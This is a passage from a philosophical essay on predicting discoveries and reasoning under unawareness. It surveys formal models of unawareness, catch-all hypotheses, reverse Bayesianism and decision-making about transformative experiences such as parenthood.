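- When the agent considers "whichever action turns out to be best", it must value this at least as highly as it would value the best action if it knew which one that was.

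Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A player may be confident of finding a good move, but can rarely say exactly how good it will be without looking for it. Demski and colleagues suggest using logical induction to model agents that have not yet done all the relevant calculations, but this does not yet give such a theorem, partly because a logical inductor's early credences can be almost anything.

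Trust in this sense is also weaker than knowing that one's conclusions will be true. An agent may expect its later self to make some mistakes and still have no reason to modify it, because it doesn't know which conclusions will be wrong or how to prevent the errors.

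## Discoveries that need concepts one does not yet have

An agent that trusts its later conclusions without predicting them may still know what they will be about. For example, it knows on Thursday that it will reach a conclusion on Friday about whether N is prime. Other discoveries are harder to foresee, because nobody can say what they are about until someone has come up with the necessary concepts.

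Alasdair MacIntyre gives an example in *After Virtue* (1981) that he credits Popper with suggesting. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When the other asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just invented it by describing it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that consists mainly of a radically new concept.

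### Forecasts that leave the concept out

MacIntyre is right about forecasts that use the new concept. But a forecaster can also describe an invention by what it will do. Someone in the Stone Age could have made any of these forecasts:

- "Someone will invent something useful."
- "Someone will invent a device that makes heavy loads easier to move."
- "Someone will invent a device that carries loads on round pieces of wood, each turning on a rod through its centre."

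The invention of the wheel would make all three forecasts true, but only the one about round pieces of wood reveals the invention. Someone could predict a device for moving heavy loads without knowing how it would work, perhaps because everyone complains about carrying things and several people are good at making tools. By Rescher's trade-off, each added detail makes a forecast less secure. When the forecast is about a new concept, adding enough detail also completes the discovery.

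Even the most detailed forecast uses only words the forecaster already knows. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) distinguish new combinations of concepts, such as a greenhouse effect on a global scale, from completely new concepts, such as the electron before the late nineteenth century. The wheel looks like a new combination, since Stone Age people could already think about round things, rods and turning, but nobody had put these ideas together. The distinction is not sharp, though, because a physicist in 1850 could perhaps have described an electron as a tiny charged part of an atom.

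The wheel also suits MacIntyre's argument unusually well because anyone who understands a description of a wheel and has tools can probably make one. By contrast, people had the concept of an atomic bomb decades before anyone could build one.

### Questions that nobody can ask yet

Rescher argues that we cannot foresee even the questions of future science, let alone the answers. In 1800 nobody could have asked how much charge an electron carries, because nobody had the concept of an electron. New questions often depend on discoveries in this way, so a forecaster would have to foresee the discoveries to list the questions.

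This is correct for questions that need a new concept, but people can foresee many questions in outline. A chemist in 1800 could have known that later chemists would discover new substances and ask how heavy they were, what they reacted with and whether they were poisonous. The Stone Age forecaster could predict that people would ask how much the new device could carry.

Such general questions are useful when people have the concepts they need but are not thinking about them. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, by releasing a moth. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and overlooks the possibility that it will eat native plants instead. The question "What else might go wrong?" could have brought this possibility to mind. In the real case, in Australia in the 1920s, the moth eradicated the cactus, but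 some similar releases ended badly.

General questions help less when hardly anyone knows the relevant science. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. Scientists had discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate, but few people knew this until the 1970s. An official who asked about the disadvantages of coal would probably not have heard about warming, which now seems the most important one.

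### Why standard models have trouble with unawareness

An agent is unaware of a possibility if it has not occurred to the agent. This differs from ordinary ignorance, such as that of the agent with the covered coin, who knows that it does not know how the coin landed. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations might rule out the driveway. This person does not know that the regulations forbid the driveway, and is not aware of not knowing it.

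One could try to represent unawareness by dropping negative introspection, the principle that agents know when they don't know something. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. If a person had broken in, the dog would have barked, and if a strange dog had got in, the cat would have howled. Neither animal made a sound, so Holmes infers that there was no intruder. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three cases possible: a person, a strange dog, or no intruder. He does not know that a person broke in. But in the first case the dog barks and he does know it, and since he can't rule that case out, he does not know that he lacks this knowledge. He therefore seems to be unaware of the possibility that a person broke in.

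Dekel and colleagues show that this approach fails if unawareness meets three conditions. Let Up mean that the agent is unaware of p.

- Plausibility: Up → (¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp). An agent that is unaware of p does not know p, and does not know that it does not know p.
- KU introspection: ¬KUp. The agent never knows, of a particular p, that it is unaware of p.
- AU introspection: Up → UUp. An agent that is unaware of p is also unaware of being unaware of p.

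Now suppose that the agent is unaware of p:

1. Up. This is the assumption.
2. UUp. This follows by AU introspection.
3. ¬K¬KUp. This follows by applying Plausibility to Up.
4. K¬KUp. By KU introspection, ¬KUp is true in every possibility, and in these models the agent knows whatever is true in every possibility.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the agent is never unaware of anything. Giving up the assumption that the agent knows every logical truth does not solve the problem. Suppose the only logical truths it knows are very simple ones about things it is aware of, such as "if p, then p". Dekel and colleagues prove that if such an agent is unaware of even one thing, it is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

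Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that these models use the same possibilities to describe how the world might be from both the logician's point of view and the agent's. Suppose a logician wants to describe a yard that may contain a fox, and Zoe has never thought of foxes. The logician's possibilities must specify whether there is a fox, but Zoe's should not mention one. They therefore suggest adding possibilities in which "there is a fox" is neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops a more general model that also covers what several agents know about one another's awareness.

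Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, reply that the proof assumes too much by applying its three conditions to every possibility in a model. Some possibilities are situations the logician wants to describe, and others only represent what the agent leaves open. The conditions are plausible for the situations the logician wants to describe. But line 3 can be true only if the agent leaves open a possibility in which it knows that it is unaware of p, and KU introspection fails there. Fritz and Lederman construct a standard three-possibility model in which the agent is unaware of something and the conditions hold in the situations the logician wants to describe.

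This seems a good reply to the proof, but Fritz and Lederman identify another difficulty. Suppose that anyone who is aware of "A and B" is aware of both A and B, and that anyone who is aware of "not A" is aware of A. In a standard model, "there is a hen" is the same proposition as "there is a hen, and there is not both a fox and no fox", because they are true in the same possibilities. So if Zoe is aware of hens, she is aware of "there is not both a fox and no fox", and therefore of foxes and, by the same reasoning, of everything else.

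Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, answers that this confuses a sentence with the set of situations in which it is true. For example, every square is a rhombus, so "the tile is square" is true in the same situations as "the tile is square and is a rhombus". A child can understand the shorter sentence without having the concept of a rhombus. If awareness is a relation to sets of situations, someone can be aware of a combined claim without being aware of its parts.

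Holliday's model uses partial possibilities, which leave some questions unsettled. The version for Watson has three possibilities: one in which the dog barks, one in which it does not, and a coarser one that leaves this unsettled. If the dog barks, Watson is aware of all three. If it stays silent, he is aware only of the coarser one, so he does not distinguish barking from silence. The model avoids the contradiction by slightly weakening Plausibility.

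A model built from sets of situations can represent a reasoner's failure to draw a distinction. But it does not represent which words the reasoner has, and the reasoner needs words to state a prediction about a discovery.

### Knowing that something is missing

The logic of Halpern and Rêgo lists the sentences an agent is aware of and allows the agent to reason about what is not on the list. As before, Aφ means that the agent is aware of φ, and Xφ means that it knows φ explicitly. If ∃x means "there is a sentence x such that", these two statements differ:

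- X(∃x ¬Ax): the agent knows that there is something it is unaware of.
- ∃x X(¬Ax): there is something in particular that the agent knows it is unaware of.

An agent can know that there is something it is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist. The doctor knows that the specialist is aware of things that could help the patient, but cannot say what they are because the doctor is unaware of them.

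Suppose instead that the doctor explicitly knew "I am unaware of treatment T". The doctor would then be aware of that sentence. Being aware of a sentence is usually assumed to include being aware of its parts, so the doctor would be aware of treatment T. But whatever is known is true, so the doctor would also be unaware of T, which is a contradiction. Like a Moore sentence, "I am unaware of treatment T" can be true of the doctor, but the doctor cannot know it.

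The two formulas differ only in the position of "there is". Similarly, in the coin example, the position of "or" distinguished knowing that one will learn the answer from knowing which answer it will be.

The 2006 logic could not represent an agent that was unsure whether it was aware of everything. All possibilities shared one language, and the agent had the same list of sentences in every possibility it left open. Any sentence missing from the list in one of these possibilities was therefore missing in all of them, so the agent knew either that its awareness was incomplete or that it was aware of everything.

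Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, solved this by giving each possibility its own language. Zoe can now leave open one possibility whose language contains only sentences about hens and dogs, and another whose language has an extra sentence q. She is aware of everything there is to say in the first but not in the second, so she doesn't know whether she has overlooked something. q is only a label for whatever she has overlooked, and replacing it with a different letter would not change what she knows.

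The agent can also have partial information about what it is missing. The doctor may know that the specialist is aware of a certain fact and knows that it is true. Halpern and Rêgo note that an agent may eventually have enough partial information to describe a concept and communicate about it, and that people then usually name it. This happens as the forecasts about moving heavy loads become more detailed. Halpern and Rêgo do not model how acquiring the name changes the agent's language.

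### How probable is something nobody has thought of?

An agent that knows it may have overlooked something could try to give that possibility a probability. The usual method is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis "something I have not thought of". *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) describes someone who receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, but has never heard of short stories. A catch-all would cover any other kind of book.

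Many philosophers distrust the catch-all. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability", since we normally judge a hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence, and we cannot say how well an unknown hypothesis would predict it. Some philosophers therefore assign probabilities only to the possibilities the agent has thought of. They change the list when awareness growth occurs, meaning that the agent starts to consider a possibility or concept it previously could not.

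In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such changes called reverse Bayesianism. When new possibilities come to mind, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Suppose the person gives "novel" a probability of 0.6 and "poems" 0.4, then hears about short stories for the first time and gives them 0.2. "Novel" and "poems" must then share the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio of 3 to 2.

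| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Poems | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Short stories | – | 0.2 |

If the person later rules out short stories, conditionalization restores the old probabilities, because 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get, so the person cannot use it to predict their later credences, even if they know they are about to hear of a new kind of book.

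The rule is controversial. Suppose the parcel is very thin, but the person has never considered that thickness might be related to the kind of book. When they think of this, they should become more confident of poems and less confident of a novel, although they have made no new observation. A defender could reply that the ratio changes only because the person is now using old evidence properly. De Canson notes that several philosophers think whether the rule holds depends on how one represents awareness growth.

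De Canson argues that the orthodox Bayesian theory needs no such repair, because the objection to the catch-all fails. People can know relevant things about a hypothesis without knowing its content. If the person's friend loves experimental literature, the book is probably something less conventional than a novel or a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories scientists have abandoned may reasonably be confident that the correct theory is one nobody has thought of. Ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. Someone with no training in physics may understand neither of two named theories and have no idea how probable they are.

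On de Canson's view, awareness growth is always an increase in the ability to draw distinctions. If the person starts with 0.54 for "novel", 0.36 for "poems" and 0.1 for "something else", hearing about short stories splits "something else" into two parts:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Poems | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Something else | 0.1 | Short stories 0.07, something else still 0.03 |

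This treats discovering short stories in the same way as discovering that poems can be in verse or prose. De Canson also points out that the standard theory requires a catch-all even for people who do not expect their awareness to grow, because anyone with a credence in "it is a novel or a collection of poems" must also have a credence in its negation.

De Canson makes a good case that a catch-all can have a reasonable probability, but this does not provide a complete table of the agent's possible future credences. Before hearing of short stories, the agent can expect their credence in "neither a novel nor poems" to stay at 0.1 on average, but they cannot include a row for their future credence in "short stories" because they don't have that concept. The standard theory also does not determine the split of 0.1 into 0.07 and 0.03.

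An agent without a catch-all may assign probability zero to what actually happens. Conditionalization then fails, because it would require dividing by zero. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø 2026) proposes a model for such cases. In one example, the governor of an Indian city under British rule pays people for dead cobras. People start breeding cobras for the reward, some escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. None of the causal theories the governor took seriously can explain this.

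The model adds backup credences for every set of causal theories the evidence might point to, including sets the agent currently gives zero probability. When the evidence contradicts everything the governor believed, he switches to the backup credences for the theories it points to. Halpern and colleagues treat these credences as the modeller's description of how he would react, not as beliefs he consciously holds. So an outsider could predict his response to the surprise even though he could not predict it himself.

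Surprises like this may also never come. In another of their examples, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members think the sun would not rise otherwise. Since they never miss a day, they never see evidence against their theory.

### Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of life's most important decisions involve experiences that people cannot imagine beforehand. Paul compares these experiences to seeing colour for the first time. In an example from Frank Jackson, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and however much she learns about colour from books and other people, she does not know what it is like to see it. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. If someone's decision depends on what parenthood will be like for them, they cannot make it rationally in the usual way, because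 they do not know how to value one of the outcomes.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that parenthood can change people in this way, and interpret the change as awareness growth. Future parents may be unable to say what the possible experiences are, let alone which they will have. For example, new parents may discover a kind of tiredness they had never considered, or realise for the first time that how sociable their child is affects how much they enjoy other people's company.

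But Steele and Stefánsson deny that this makes a rational decision impossible. They add a catch-all to the list of things that might happen, and argue that people can give its outcomes a value as well as a probability. Economists can often infer this value from a person's choices. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that things will turn out in one of the ways they have thought of, in which case parenthood would be 10 points better for them than remaining childless. If they still prefer to remain childless, they must expect parenthood to be more than 90 points worse in the remaining cases, because

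0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0.

This calculation reveals how the person values the unknown, but not whether they have good reason to value it that way. To address this, Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle called Awareness Reflection. It resembles the reflection principle for credences, but applies to values. Let v be how the agent values outcomes now, and let v⁺ be a way it might value them after its awareness has grown. For any outcome o,

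v(o | v⁺) = v⁺(o).

If the agent supposes that its more aware self will give o a certain value, it should give o the same value under that supposition. Usually the agent does not know what its later values will be. If it expects nothing but its values to change, and does not care which values it ends up with, its present value for o should be the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. For example, someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that they will value the unforeseen side of parenthood at 20, and a 30% chance that they will value it at −10, should value it now at

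0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 11.

Steele and Stefánsson derive the principle from a more general one about preferences, which they defend by arguing that people who violate it expose themselves to a sure loss. The principle requires the agent to defer only to a later self that is more aware and otherwise no worse, so it doesn't require anyone to defer to a self under the influence of a drug like LSQ.

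Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people can base the probabilities in the example on what they learn from others who have had the experience, and on how similar decisions turned out in the past. Simon Grant and John Quiggin had proposed a simpler lesson from experience for environmental decisions, that unexpected consequences are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think that people can do better by considering the type of decision. For example, someone who has changed careers before may have found some surprises moderately good and others moderately bad.

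In Karni and Vierø's 2017 model of "awareness of unawareness", an agent thinks it may encounter outcomes it cannot currently describe, and its choices reveal how probable it considers them and how it values them. Steele and Stefánsson read this value as a general attitude to the unknown rather than a guess about how the agent will later feel. Paul similarly suggests that people might choose parenthood for the value of finding out what it is like. Steele and Stefánsson consider this a last resort, because it reduces everything that might happen to the experience of being surprised.

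Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, use an even simpler rule for artificial agents that learn from rewards. When the agent reaches a situation that was not on its list, it assigns it the average estimated value of the situations it already knows, and adjusts that estimate as it learns more. They prove that the agent's average loss per attempt, compared with the best strategy, shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that unknown situations are very probably no better than the average known one. Like Grant and Quiggin's rule, this assumption may be reasonable in some environments and badly wrong in others.

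Steele and Stefánsson's answer to Paul has a similar weakness, because it depends on choosing the right past cases to learn from. Someone who doesn't know what parenthood is like may not know which parents they resemble. But many ordinary decisions have the same problem, and not all of them are irrational. Steele and Stefánsson seem right that a person can sometimes estimate how much they will value an experience they cannot yet imagine. The estimate does not tell them what the experience will be like, so they will still discover that if they become a parent.
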